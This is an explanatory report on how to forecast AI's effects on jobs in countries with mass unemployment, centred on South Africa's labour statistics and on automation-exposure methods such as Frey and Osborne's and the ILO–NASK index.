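# Forecasting the effects of AI on work in countries with mass unemployment

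## Unemployment, informal work and the parts of an automation forecast

An automation forecast estimates how a technology will change the number and kind of jobs in a place over a stated period. Economists based most of the well-known forecasts on the occupations, wages and labour laws of rich countries, where the large majority of adults who want paid work have it, usually with a contract. In South Africa, by contrast, 16.8 million people were in work and 8.6 million were looking for it between July and September 2026, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026), the government news agency's summary of the official survey. A method that counts only the existing jobs a machine could do will overlook people still waiting for a first job, and has no obvious place for those who live by unregistered work.

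### How the statistics class people

Statistics South Africa collects data from about 30,000 dwellings every quarter. Its *Quarterly Labour Force Survey* (2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 as employed if they did at least one hour of market work in the survey's reference week or were only temporarily away from a job. The officially unemployed had no work that week, could have started, and had looked for a job or tried to start a business in the previous four weeks. People with a job lined up for a later date also count as unemployed. The labour force is the employed and unemployed together, and the official unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. The rate was 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026.

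The expanded rate adds people who want work but have stopped searching. Most of them are "discouraged", which in the survey means that they gave up because there were no jobs in their area or none for their skills, or because they had lost hope. Stats SA publishes this measure as the combined rate of unemployment and the potential labour force, and also includes 44,000 people who are searching but could not start at once. The extra people are added to both the numerator and the denominator, giving a rate of 44.0%. The choice of rate therefore determines whether about 4.6 million people are counted as part of the problem.

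Stats SA counts employed people as underemployed if they worked fewer than 35 hours in the week and were willing and available to work more. In the second quarter there were 740,000 of them, or 4.4% of the employed. That is a small number for a country so short of jobs, because the shortage mostly leaves people with no work at all.

Informal work is paid work or self-employment outside labour law, social insurance and, usually, taxation. In South African statistics, it is counted either by type of business or by type of job, and forecasters easily confuse the two figures. The informal sector, meaning unregistered businesses that keep no accounts for tax, had 3.6 million workers, about 21% of the national total. Informal employment covered 5.4 million people, about 32% of workers, because it also includes anyone whose employer provides no basic benefits such as a pension or paid leave. About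 860,000 of the additional people worked in private households, many as domestic workers, and the remaining 980,000 or so worked for registered firms or the state.

The main test for whether work is formal or informal has also changed, from the size of the business to registration, as Stats SA's *How informality Shapes South Africa’s Employment Landscape* explains. The change took effect in the third quarter of 2025. *The Real Economy Bulletin*, from the South African research institute TIPS, estimates that it reclassified around 400,000 workers from formal to informal. A trend line drawn across that date will therefore show a surge in informal work caused by the new definition.

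One person can pass through nearly all of these categories without her life changing much. For example, a woman who sells cooked food at a taxi rank in a small Eastern Cape town two mornings a week, and wants a full-time job, is employed, underemployed and informal. She gives up the stall to hand in job applications and becomes officially unemployed. After some months she can no longer pay the fare into town, and she stops looking because there are no jobs closer to home. She is now counted as discouraged, which slightly lowers the official unemployment rate but doesn't change the expanded rate. If she plants maize for her own family, she is still not employed, because Stats SA counts only work for the market. If a registered supermarket then hires her without leave or a pension, she works in the formal sector but is in informal employment.

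### Three kinds of labour market

South Africa is the standard case of high open unemployment with little informal work. Unemployment is higher among young people and those with less schooling. In the third quarter of 2026, the official rate for people aged 15 to 34 was 47.3%. In the second quarter, the official rate was 39.2% for people who had not finished secondary school and 12.4% for graduates.

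Across much of Africa, and in Bolivia, the pattern is close to the reverse. Almost everyone who needs money works at something, on a plot, at a stall or on a motorcycle taxi, because few can afford to spend weeks only searching for a job. One hour of such work makes a person employed, so measured unemployment tends to be low, though the rate depends a good deal on how farming is counted. RNA News' *Rwanda’s unemployment rate at 15.6 pct in August 2026(Q3)* (2026) gives an official rate of 15.6% for the third quarter of 2026, with 878,000 people unemployed and 4.8 million employed. Rwanda's statisticians, like South Africa's, do not count growing food mainly for one's own household as employment. A country that does can report a rate of a few per cent even if its people live in much the same way. In such an economy, a forecaster should expect lost jobs to lower earnings and crowd trades, with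 little change in the unemployment rate.

Jordan, Egypt and Tunisia have a different problem: many educated young people are unemployed. Many of them hold out for a salaried job, often in government, while their families support them. The national unemployment rate can hide this almost entirely. Egypt's rose to 6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Shorouk News' *معدل البطالة يرتفع إلى 6% خلال الربع الثالث لعام 2026* (2026), a level that would be considered healthy in Europe. Jordan and Tunisia have long had much higher rates. AI's effect on entry-level office work matters more in these countries than the national rate suggests, because office jobs are what these young people are waiting for.

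### Why South Africa's jobless do not become street traders

In most poor countries, people who cannot find a job turn to informal work, such as selling goods. Kingdon and Knight (2000), in *Unemployment in South Africa*, asked why so few South Africans do. In a 1993 household survey, they found that 31% of the labour force was unemployed, including people who had stopped looking for work, and only 19% was in informal work. Informal workers made up about 30% of all workers, compared with an estimated 90% in India.

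Kingdon and Knight found evidence against one possible answer, that the jobless can afford to wait, as the Egyptian graduate can. They call this luxury unemployment. Average income per head in the households of the unemployed was 31% of the level for informal workers. This probably overstates the gap, since a few prosperous self-employed people raise the average for informal workers, but the medians were still 104 rand a month against 200. Some 73% of the unemployed lived in households dissatisfied with life, compared with 57% of informal workers. With income, schooling and race held constant, households were less satisfied when more of their members were unemployed, but not when more of them worked informally. The unemployed also did not seem to be forgoing work briefly to get a better job, since about two thirds of them in a 1997 survey had been without work for more than a year.

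Kingdon and Knight infer that barriers keep unemployed people out of informal work. Apartheid governments had suppressed Black-owned informal businesses through licensing, zoning and special police squads, and some local by-laws stayed in force after apartheid ended. Credit and premises are scarce in the townships, and violence is common. The inference is incomplete, as they partly admit, because they had little direct evidence about the barriers. Comparing the two groups also does not show what a particular unemployed person would earn from a stall. Schooling does not explain the difference between the groups, since informal workers had slightly less of it. Location may explain some of it, because stalls depend on passing customers and 58% of informal workers lived in towns, against 43% of the unemployed. The journal version, *Unemployment in South Africa* (2004), keeps the conclusion and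 urges government to remove the obstacles to productive informal work.

Banerjee, Galiani and colleagues (2008) put more emphasis on location in *Why Has Unemployment Risen in the New South Africa?*. Official unemployment rose from 15.6% in 1995 to 30.3% in 2001, as large numbers of people, especially African women, began looking for work while mines and farms were cutting unskilled jobs. They argue that it then stayed high partly because apartheid had put Black workers' homes far from the jobs, and transport is expensive. They followed the same people over six months in 2002 and 2003 and found that half of African job seekers were still searching at the end, compared with 31% of white job seekers (a figure based on only 61 people). They also think crime and start-up costs hold back small businesses.

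Their data do not quite fit the idea that barriers keep people out of the informal sector. Of all those actively searching for work, 9.3% were in informal work six months later, nearly as many as the 9.5% who had found formal jobs. Yet barely half of the people who started out in informal work were still in it. Too little capital, theft and a poor trading spot would explain why so many people enter informal work but do not last better than licensing would.

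The role of wages is the least settled part of the argument. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that union membership raised African men's pay by about 14% in 1995 and 23% in 2004, and bargaining councils can extend an agreement to every firm in an industry, including firms that took no part in the negotiations. This may well deter small employers, but, as Kingdon and Knight point out, it cannot stop a woman from selling food on her own account. It therefore explains the shortage of small firms better than the shortage of hawkers.

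A second wage argument is that the unemployed ask for too much, but Kingdon and Knight call the evidence inconclusive. In a 1994 survey, about half of the unemployed named a lowest acceptable wage above what Kingdon and Knight predicted they could earn, but these answers seem to have been starting points for negotiation. Another researcher told Kingdon and Knight about women trained as machinists who first said they wanted about 120 rand a week, but who all said yes when asked whether they would take a job at a nearby factory for 64. Banerjee and colleagues find the role of wage expectations "fairly opaque" and suspect that the old-age pension, which may support whole households, plays some part among the young.

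Competition from formal businesses is another possible explanation. *Formal-Informal Economy Linkages and Unemployment in South Africa* models the whole economy, with informal producers competing against formal ones for customers. In its simulations, freer trade creates formal jobs and helps informal traders but hurts people who make things informally. That would explain why the informal sector has many sellers and few makers, though the effect was simulated, not observed.

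Most of this evidence is more than twenty years old, but the broader judgement of Banerjee and colleagues has held up. Writing when the official unemployment rate was about 26%, they judged that the unemployment was structural, meaning that it comes from how the economy is built and persists through booms, and that it would not correct itself. Creamer Media (2026) reported that the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for a year or more rose from 66.9% at the end of 2015 to 79.7% at the end of 2025. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that informal work will automatically absorb people who lose their jobs, or that losing a job in Cape Town has the same effects as losing one in a former homeland.

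### How technology changes the demand for labour

A job is made up of tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have done the most to turn this observation into a theory. In outline, technology affects the demand for workers in three ways. An insurer in Johannesburg with 100 claims clerks can serve as an example (the numbers are invented).

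Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks starts using AI to settle routine claims, and 60 clerks can now do the work of 100. This loss of jobs to the software is called displacement. Because each claim now costs less to handle, the insurer lowers its premiums and sells more policies, and the additional claims bring the number of clerks back up to 72. New work, such as reviewing the cases that the software rejects, employs another 6 people, so the insurer ends with 78 staff. If the lower premiums had increased sales more, it could have ended with 110. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether employment rises or falls. The insurer might also have used the same software mainly to help clerks with harder claims (augmentation) rather than to do the work in their place (automation).

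Mass unemployment changes how well the offsetting forces work. Lower premiums create jobs at home only if the customers live in the country and have money to spend. New tasks tend to require qualifications, and South Africa's graduates already have the lowest unemployment of any group. In textbook accounts, displaced workers also bid wages down until somebody hires them. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that South African wages fall somewhat in response to local unemployment when the broad rate is between 10% and 30%, but stop responding above 30%. The national rate on a similar measure is now 44%.

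### From jobs to people: the parts of a forecast

A forecast for a country with mass unemployment has more steps than one for Germany or the United States, and the order matters because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

1. Choose the outcome, its date, and the baseline, which is what would have happened to jobs without further AI.
2. Estimate exposure, the extent to which AI could technically do or assist the tasks of each job. This is not yet a prediction of job loss.
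3. Estimate adoption, the actual use of AI by local employers and workers.
4. Add offshore services, such as call centres, where a customer in another country makes the decision.
5. Add the factory jobs that may never come. Many poorer countries have seen manufacturing's share of employment peak early and low, a pattern known as premature deindustrialization.
6. Estimate absorption, the share of displaced workers and new jobseekers who find other work, formal or informal.
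7. Test the result against job data, and allow for AI that improves faster than expected.
8. Only then ask what follows for political unrest and for policy.

To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the running example uses 1,000 working-age adults in the same proportions as South Africa. The starting figures come from the survey for April to June 2026.

| Group | South Africa, millions | Per 1,000 adults aged 15–64 |
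|---|---|---|
| Employed formally | 11.3 | 268 |
| Employed informally | 5.4 | 128 |
| Seeking work (officially unemployed) | 8.5 | 200 |
| Discouraged | 3.7 | 87 |
| Others | 13.4 | 317 |
| Total | 42.3 | 1,000 |

"Formal" and "informal" here describe the job, not the firm. The "others" include about 145 students, people who are ill or keep house, and 21 people who count in the expanded unemployment rate but are not classed as discouraged. Most of those 21 want work and could start, but gave some other reason for not looking. From the table, the official unemployment rate is 200 out of the 596 people who work or search, or 33.6%. The expanded rate adds the discouraged and those 21 people to both numbers, which makes it 308 out of 704, or 43.8%.

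The table uses second-quarter figures because the third-quarter results that SAnews published divide workers only by type of employer. The working-age population grew by 117,000 in the meantime, according to Daily Trust's *South Africa's Unemployment Rate Rises to 33.7 Percent* (2026). Updating the totals would make little difference, moving about four people from "others" into work, search and discouragement. Formal-sector employment rose by 268,000, so the table's first line is probably a few people too low. A more lasting weakness is the survey's low response rate in Johannesburg, where much of the country's office work is done. It was just under 70%, compared with 87% nationally.

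Only 396 of the 1,000 have any work, compared with an international norm of about 600, according to TIPS. Of the 200 who are searching, about 50 lost a job and 89 are new entrants to the labour market. AI could keep those 89 out of work even if it displaced no one who has a job.

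## Choosing what to forecast, and how the first automation forecasts fared

The best-known automation forecasts of the 2010s estimated what share of existing jobs a machine could do, so they left out those 89 new entrants. Several also relied on the same set of scores for American occupations, so the way two Oxford researchers produced those scores matters a good deal for forecasts about Cambodia and South Africa.

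### How Frey and Osborne scored American jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. After merging similar entries, they had 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, or 97% of US employment in 2010. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

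To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O*NET ratings that describe work that was still hard to automate. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two creativity, and four dealing with people, such as negotiation and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model of how the hand labels varied with these ratings. The model gave each occupation a score f, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts into a probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

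Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if they put its probability of automation above 0.7. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers. The 47% is easy to misread as the chance that any given job will disappear.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and predicting the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guesswork. That is a good result, but it only shows that the model could recover the researchers' opinions from the ratings, not that the opinions were right. They accept that nobody can tell whether an occupation is computerisable until someone has computerised it.

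Frey and Osborne were more careful about the 47% than most people who repeated it. They expected these jobs to be automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and declined to estimate how many employers would actually automate. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Of these omissions, wages matter most for poor countries. Frey and Osborne cite evidence that eighteenth-century cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain, because wages there were much higher relative to the cost of capital.

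### Half of all jobs, or a tenth

An occupation-level method assumes that everyone with the same job title does the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) instead looked at the tasks that individual workers did. It found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 rich and middle-income countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The United States was among them, so its share was at most 12%, compared with 47% under the occupation-level method, although the technology had not changed.

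Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 bookkeepers and the occupation as a whole scores 0.9. An occupation-level count puts all 100 above the 0.7 line. Suppose also that only 15 of them spend the whole day entering invoices, while the other 85 also chase late payers and advise the owner, which pulls their own scores below 0.7. A task-level count then puts only those 15 above the line.

The lower figure, which many readers found reassuring, corrects a real error, but it can miss job losses because a job can fall below the threshold for being counted as automatable and still disappear. None of the 100 claims clerks at the Johannesburg insurer had a job that software could do entirely, yet 60 of them could do the work of 100 once it handled the routine claims. A count of automatable jobs there might have been zero. The 9% is also an average for countries with far more schooling than most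 of the world. In a summary for the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), the researchers noted that countries with fewer university graduates typically had larger shares of automatable jobs.

Task-level estimates for poorer countries are limited by the available data. Dawoud, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, used a language model to break 9,978 Egyptian job advertisements from 2024 into tasks, and judged which tasks generative AI could do. They rated 20.9% of the advertised jobs as high-risk. But about 81% of the advertisements were for managers and professionals, and the job sites that carried them mostly serve formal employers. Only 17 advertisements were for machine operators, whose average risk is 36.9% in one part of the paper and 51.8% in another. The estimate may be useful to an Egyptian graduate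 looking at office vacancies, but it does not represent Egypt's workforce as a whole.

### Carrying the American scores to poorer countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to occupations in several dozen developing countries and weighted them by employment. Looking only at what was technically possible, it concluded that two thirds of all jobs in the developing world could be automated "in coming decades". Estimates for the United States and Europe were lower, at 50% to 60%. The Bank attributed the gap to rich countries having already lost many of their routine jobs.

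Ethiopia, where most people farm small plots, has the highest share in the Bank's country chart. This should have made readers suspicious, because O*NET describes American work done with American equipment. An Iowa farmhand's score is a poor guide to the work of a smallholder with an ox-drawn plough.

The Bank made one large adjustment, lowering each country's share according to how long earlier technologies had taken to spread there, but it didn't specify when the adjusted share would be reached. It also gave reasons to expect delay. In 11 developing countries with suitable surveys, only about a third of urban workers used a computer at work. Wages were low, so machines saved employers less money, and more jobs depended on manual dexterity. The Bank therefore judged that large net job losses from automation "should not be a concern for most developing countries in the short term".

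Even then, low wages did not protect every worker from automation. The World Bank reports that automation at Pakistan's central bank made 3,000 of its 12,000 employees redundant, and that Indonesia's treasury redefined or reassigned the jobs of about 5,000 of the 8,000 people who had processed payments. Most of those who lost their jobs in Pakistan were low-skilled, and the savings went towards higher pay for those who stayed.

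In the same year the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, applied the American scores to Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, with special attention to export industries such as garments and electronics. Aravindan (2016), in *Millions of South East Asian jobs may be lost to robots*, reported for Reuters that 137 million workers, or 56%, were at high risk of losing their jobs within two decades, and that garment workers were particularly vulnerable. The story wrongly described the 137 million as salaried workers. They are 56% of about 245 million people, which is roughly everyone who had any work in the five countries, including farmers and street vendors. Newspaper readers were also told how many people might lose their jobs, when the scores estimated only what machines could do.

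### What happened next

The jobs did not disappear on anything like that scale. Cambodia's garment and footwear factories and Vietnam's electronics plants employed more people in 2024 than they had in 2016. Frey and Osborne scored the jobs that existed in the United States in 2010, and the country had over 20 million more jobs in 2025.

These totals are weaker evidence about the effects of automation than they seem. In 2010 the United States was barely out of a deep recession, so employment was likely to rise whatever effect computers had. Much of the growth in South-East Asian factories came from companies moving production out of China. Employment can grow for such reasons even while machines reduce the number of workers needed to make each shirt or phone.

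The bigger difficulty is that most of the forecasts could not have failed.

| Forecast | Headline | Horizon | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US jobs at high risk | "Perhaps a decade or two" | No: no firm date, and no claim about jobs lost |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9% of jobs automatable in 21 countries | None | No: an estimate of what is possible |
| World Bank, technical potential | Two thirds of jobs in developing countries | "Coming decades" | No |
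| World Bank, net job losses | No large losses in most developing countries | "Short term" | Roughly, and it has held up |
| ILO, as Aravindan reported it | 56% of workers in five countries at high risk of losing their jobs | Two decades, to about 2036 | Only if "high risk" means a stated probability |

The ILO figure would have been easier to test if it had come with a probability. If "high risk" meant at least a 70% chance that each job would be gone by 2036, as the original cut-off suggests, the five countries should expect to lose at least 96 million of the 137 million jobs. On that reading the forecast is doing badly, because nothing close to half of those losses has happened in the first ten years. But if the figure only describes technical potential, it could still be right even if all 137 million workers were in the same jobs in 2036.

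Frey and Osborne made one testable prediction, about the order in which machines would take over work. They expected transport, office support and factory production to go first. Automation would then slow while engineers struggled to make machines dexterous and able to work in cluttered spaces, and creative and socially demanding work would go last. The prediction about office support still looks right, and robots still struggle in cluttered rooms. The prediction about creative and social work has held up badly. Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs had failed to pass as human in an annual contest, and they listed mathematicians among the workers protected by creativity. AI systems now converse fluently and prove new theorems. A ranking of occupations from 2013 is therefore a poor starting point for a forecast made in 2026, even where its total looks plausible.

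### Choosing the outcome

In a country like South Africa, the official unemployment rate can fall when people lose jobs, although it is the obvious thing to forecast because governments publish it and voters know it. Of the 1,000 adults in the running example, 396 work and 200 are looking for work. If 10 workers lose their jobs to AI and start looking, while 30 of those already looking lose hope and stop, the unemployment rate falls even though fewer people work.

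- Official rate before: 200 ÷ (396 + 200) = 33.6%
- Official rate after: 180 ÷ (386 + 180) = 31.8%

The official unemployment rate has fallen by almost two percentage points, although fewer people have work. The expanded rate, which still counts the 30 who gave up looking, rises from 43.8% to 45.2%. A forecaster who had predicted that AI would push up official unemployment would have been scored as wrong, despite being right that jobs would be lost.

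Counting the people in work avoids this problem because the count does not depend on whether the others are looking for work. But it counts a woman who sells food two mornings a week the same as a bank clerk. If the clerk loses her job and opens a stall, total employment does not change. Counting only formal jobs would capture her loss, provided that the forecaster fixes the definition of a formal job in advance. South Africa's change of definition in 2025 moved more than 9 of every 1,000 adults out of the formal category, which could easily exceed the effect of AI over several years.

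Where nearly everyone works informally, as in Rwanda, lost jobs show up mainly as lower earnings, so earnings are the better outcome to forecast. They are harder to measure, though. A motorcycle-taxi driver may not know his monthly profit, so his answer in a survey will be rough.

In Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia, the most informative measure is probably young people's entry into formal work, such as the share of people aged 20 to 24 and out of education who hold a formal job. This measure should also change early, because dismissing staff can be slow and expensive, while an employer who needs fewer clerks can stop hiring new ones. The existing clerks then keep their jobs, and most of the harm falls on people who never had one.

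For South Africa, the best main outcome to forecast seems to be formal jobs per 1,000 adults, with informal jobs reported alongside to show any shift between the two. Young people's entry into work deserves a separate forecast because so many of the country's job seekers are new to the labour market.

### Fixing the baseline and the date

Frey and Osborne describe an experiment that would settle the effect of a technology, in which only one of two identical economies with no outside trade receives the technology. Forecasters cannot run this experiment, so they need an explicit baseline instead. In a growing population, a baseline of "no change" can mean two different things.

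At its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, South Africa's working-age population will increase by about 2.3 million in five years. If the number of jobs doesn't change, the number of people in work per 1,000 of working age will fall from 396 to about 375, even if AI has no effect. A forecaster who attributed this fall to AI would overstate its effect by 21 jobs per 1,000. The economy would have to add roughly 930,000 jobs to keep the proportion at 396.

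The running example uses the constant proportion because it is simple and easy to replace. The outcome is the number of people in formal and informal work per 1,000 adults in the second quarter of 2031, and the baseline is 268 formal and 128 informal. The baseline includes the effects of AI that employers were already using in 2026. Readers who expect South Africa to do better or worse for other reasons, such as electricity supply or world demand for its minerals, can change the baseline and keep the same estimate of AI's effect.

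Forecasting five years ahead is a compromise. Over one year, hiring cycles and survey error will probably hide any effect of AI. Over twenty years, the forecaster has to guess what machines will be able to do, which is where the 2013 forecast went wrong, and people discover the mistake too late for it to be useful. A check in 2028 would show whether the forecast is starting to diverge from actual results.

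### A probability that can be scored

A forecast becomes testable when a stranger with the published data could decide whether it came true. An example would be: "There is a 70% chance that in the second quarter of 2031 South Africa's labour force survey will count fewer than 260 formal jobs per 1,000 people aged 15 to 64, using the definition introduced in 2025." (The 70% and the 260 are only for illustration.)

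The usual way to grade such a statement is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if formal jobs fall below 260 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, exaggerated forecasts score badly. Suppose that events of this kind happen seven times in ten. A forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. One who always says 95% will average 0.27, which is worse than either.

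The score can be used to grade forecasts of the number of formal jobs, which anyone can look up in 2031, but not forecasts of how much of the change AI caused, because nobody will ever observe the baseline. A forecaster can get closer to isolating AI's effect by making paired predictions, for instance that clerical jobs will shrink by more than security guard jobs, since a recession would probably hit both. One result would still prove little, because sound 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. A dozen predictions covering different occupations, age groups and provinces, written down before the data arrive, would be a much fairer test.

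## Estimating which jobs AI could do or assist

Forecasters usually estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by scoring its tasks and averaging the scores. The most convenient scores for poorer countries come from the ILO and NASK, a Polish state research institute, because they follow the international classification of occupations (ISCO-08), which most national surveys use or can be converted to. These scores cover only generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, speech or computer code.

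### How the ILO–NASK index scores a job

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) began with Poland's national classification, which divides 2,541 occupations into 29,753 tasks. They first had three language models score every task from 0 (AI cannot do it) to 1 (AI can do it without a human operator). The models' scores differed enough that it was hard to choose among them, so the team sought human judgments.

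They sampled 2,861 tasks and recruited 1,640 people working in Poland, each of whom rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group. After removing people who mostly answered "don't know", the team had 52,558 ratings. Many of these ratings came from people with limited relevant experience. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and in about nine cases out of ten, respondents did not report doing a similar task themselves.

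Labour specialists from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks. They cut the scores for manual work heavily, lowering one welding task from the workers' average of 0.43 to 0.05. They raised some scores for desk work, such as estimating a household budget, which went from 0.37 to 0.64.

The team gave two language models both human scores for each of the 608 tasks. Each model proposed a final score with a reason, and the team averaged the two proposals. The models then adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 tasks by comparing them with similar tasks. Finally, the team gave a model these scores as examples and had it score the 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08. The team checked by hand the 364 tasks whose scores had changed most since the ILO's 2023 version.

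Each occupation then has a mean task score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely its task scores spread around the mean. Together, μ and σ determine the occupation's category.

| Category | Rule | Example (μ, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Finance and insurance clerks (0.64, 0.02) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Contact-centre information clerks (0.58, 0.06) |
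| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shopkeepers (0.43, 0.10) |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shop assistants (0.38, 0.16) |
| Minimal exposure | None of the above, μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4 | Motorcycle drivers (0.25, 0.17) |
| Not exposed | All other occupations | Primary school teachers (0.26, 0.09) |

The claims clerks at the invented Johannesburg insurer belong in the top row. Their mean is high and their spread is tiny, so AI could do a good part of nearly every task they have. A shop assistant has some tasks that AI could do and many that it could not.

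Researchers tend to treat gradients 3 and 4 as automation-prone and gradients 1 and 2 as augmentation-prone. The scores don't fully support the second label, because the workers and specialists rated only whether AI could do a task, not whether it would help a person do it better. Researchers assume that someone whose tasks have very mixed scores will keep the job and get help with part of it. That seems reasonable for a shop assistant whose employer has computerised the stock, but less reasonable for market stallholders, who are also in gradient 1, with a mean score of 0.35.

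The classifications also depend a good deal on the cut-offs. Graphic designers, accounting assistants and commercial sales representatives all have a mean of 0.49, so a rise of 0.01 would move them from augmentation-prone to automation-prone. Car and taxi drivers (0.28, 0.23) count as exposed, but a small difference in scores excludes motorcycle drivers, who are a large occupation in cities with many motorcycle taxis.

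Two other weaknesses affect every occupation. The classification does not record how long each task takes, so a task done once a year counts as much as one done every day. The scores also describe AI at the start of 2025. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues had lowered many clerical scores from the 2023 version, because experience showed that tasks such as taking meeting notes still needed a lot of human effort. AI has improved so much since then that the lowered scores may now be too low.

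### From occupations to a national figure

To get a national figure, a forecaster multiplies the number of people in each occupation by its exposure and adds up the results:

Exposed jobs = Σ (Nₒ × eₒ)

Here Nₒ is the number of people in occupation o, and eₒ is 1 if the occupation falls in the chosen gradients and 0 otherwise. Dividing by total employment gives the share of workers in those gradients. If the mean score μₒ replaces eₒ, the same division gives average exposure.

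Suppose a supermarket company employs 10 office clerks (mean score 0.60), 60 shop assistants (0.38) and 30 lorry drivers (0.24).

- Automation-prone jobs: 10
- Augmentation-prone jobs: 60
- Average exposure: (10 × 0.60 + 60 × 0.38 + 30 × 0.24) ÷ 100 = 0.36

A newspaper could truthfully report that 70% of the company's jobs are exposed to AI, that only 10% are at high risk, or that average exposure is 0.36. Before comparing two national estimates, readers need to know which of these measures each one uses.

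In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) estimated how many jobs AI could do or assist in 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's workers. They had survey records of individual workers for 50 countries, but only totals for broader occupational groups for the rest. For each of those countries, they used the average exposure of each group in a similar country, matched on mix of occupations, internet use, income, region and population. The estimates for countries with poor data therefore partly reflect the workforce of another country.

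An estimated 17% of employment is in the augmentation-prone gradients and 8% in the automation-prone ones. Total exposure rises with national income, from about 15% of jobs in low-income countries to 32% in high-income ones, and automation-prone jobs account for most of the difference. In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men have such jobs. The figures are 10% and 6% in upper-middle-income countries, and below 3% for both sexes in low-income countries. Women are more exposed because they do more of the clerical work. Young people are also more exposed in upper-middle-income countries, where 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 have automation-prone jobs, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65.

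Augmentation-prone jobs are spread much more evenly between rich and poor countries. In low-income countries, shops and wholesalers have the largest share of exposed workers. In the 16 Latin American and African countries with data on household income or spending, the exposed occupations below the median were mostly those of drivers, sellers, craft workers and labourers, all in gradient 1. Much of the apparent potential for AI assistance in such countries therefore comes from sellers and drivers, and AI could do only a minority of their tasks.

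A different index gives the same ranking of country groups. *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) used scores developed by Edward Felten and colleagues. They had matched abilities of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to the human abilities that American occupations require. On a scale from 0 to 100, average exposure was 62 in the United States, 49 in upper-middle-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries and 37 in low-income countries.

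### Which exposed workers are online

A worker without an internet connection can't make much use of ChatGPT. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler therefore divided exposed workers into those with and without internet access, in 49 countries that account for 43% of world employment. Most of the surveys they used recorded internet access. For the rest, they predicted it from facts such as a worker's education, age and occupation, using a model that was right 83% of the time where they could check it.

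In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only 10% of the people in those jobs have internet access, so just 1.2% of all workers are in jobs that are both exposed and connected. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them have internet access. The gap in access is just as wide among shop assistants, who make up 5.1% of workers in Guinea-Bissau and 6.7% in Poland. Only 4.3% of Guinea-Bissau's shop assistants have internet access, compared with nearly all of Poland's.

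People in automation-prone jobs are much more likely to have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2% of graduates have such jobs, and 72% of those graduates are online. Across the whole sample, 66.9 million of the 441.8 million augmentation-prone jobs, or about 15%, lack internet access. The true gap in access is probably larger, because many of the poorest countries lack good data. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler conclude that developing countries may experience disruption from generative AI before productivity gains.

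The evidence for delayed gains may be stronger than the 15% suggests. The surveys mostly record whether workers have internet at home or use devices outside work, but a stallholder can have internet at home and still sell without it. In earlier research on Latin America and the Caribbean, Gmyrek and colleagues found that nearly half of the jobs that AI could assist lacked digital technology at work. Latin America is better connected than most of Africa, so missing equipment at work is probably a much bigger obstacle than a missing connection at home. Another obstacle is electricity, which fewer than half of people in low-income countries have access to, according to Demombynes and colleagues.

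The first half, early disruption, is harder to establish from these data. An employer can replace a clerk with software whether or not the clerk has internet at home, so the clerk's home connection is at best a sign that the office is digital. A connected clerk could also use AI to do the job better. The figures do show that poor connectivity gives most of these office workers little protection, but they don't measure whether employers will adopt the software.

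### The same job title, different work

Like the World Bank's 2016 estimate, all of these counts assume that an accountant in Accra does the same work as an accountant in Warsaw. Demombynes and colleagues accept that their American scores tend to overstate exposure in poorer countries.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler tried to correct for this with surveys from 46 countries that asked workers what they do all day. They condensed the answers into four measures:

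- computer use
- routine manual work
- non-routine analytical work, such as reading and solving problems
- non-routine work with people, such as advising and negotiating

Using data from all the countries, they then estimated how an occupation's exposure score varies with the four measures:

Exposure = f₁(computer use) + f₂(manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal) + error

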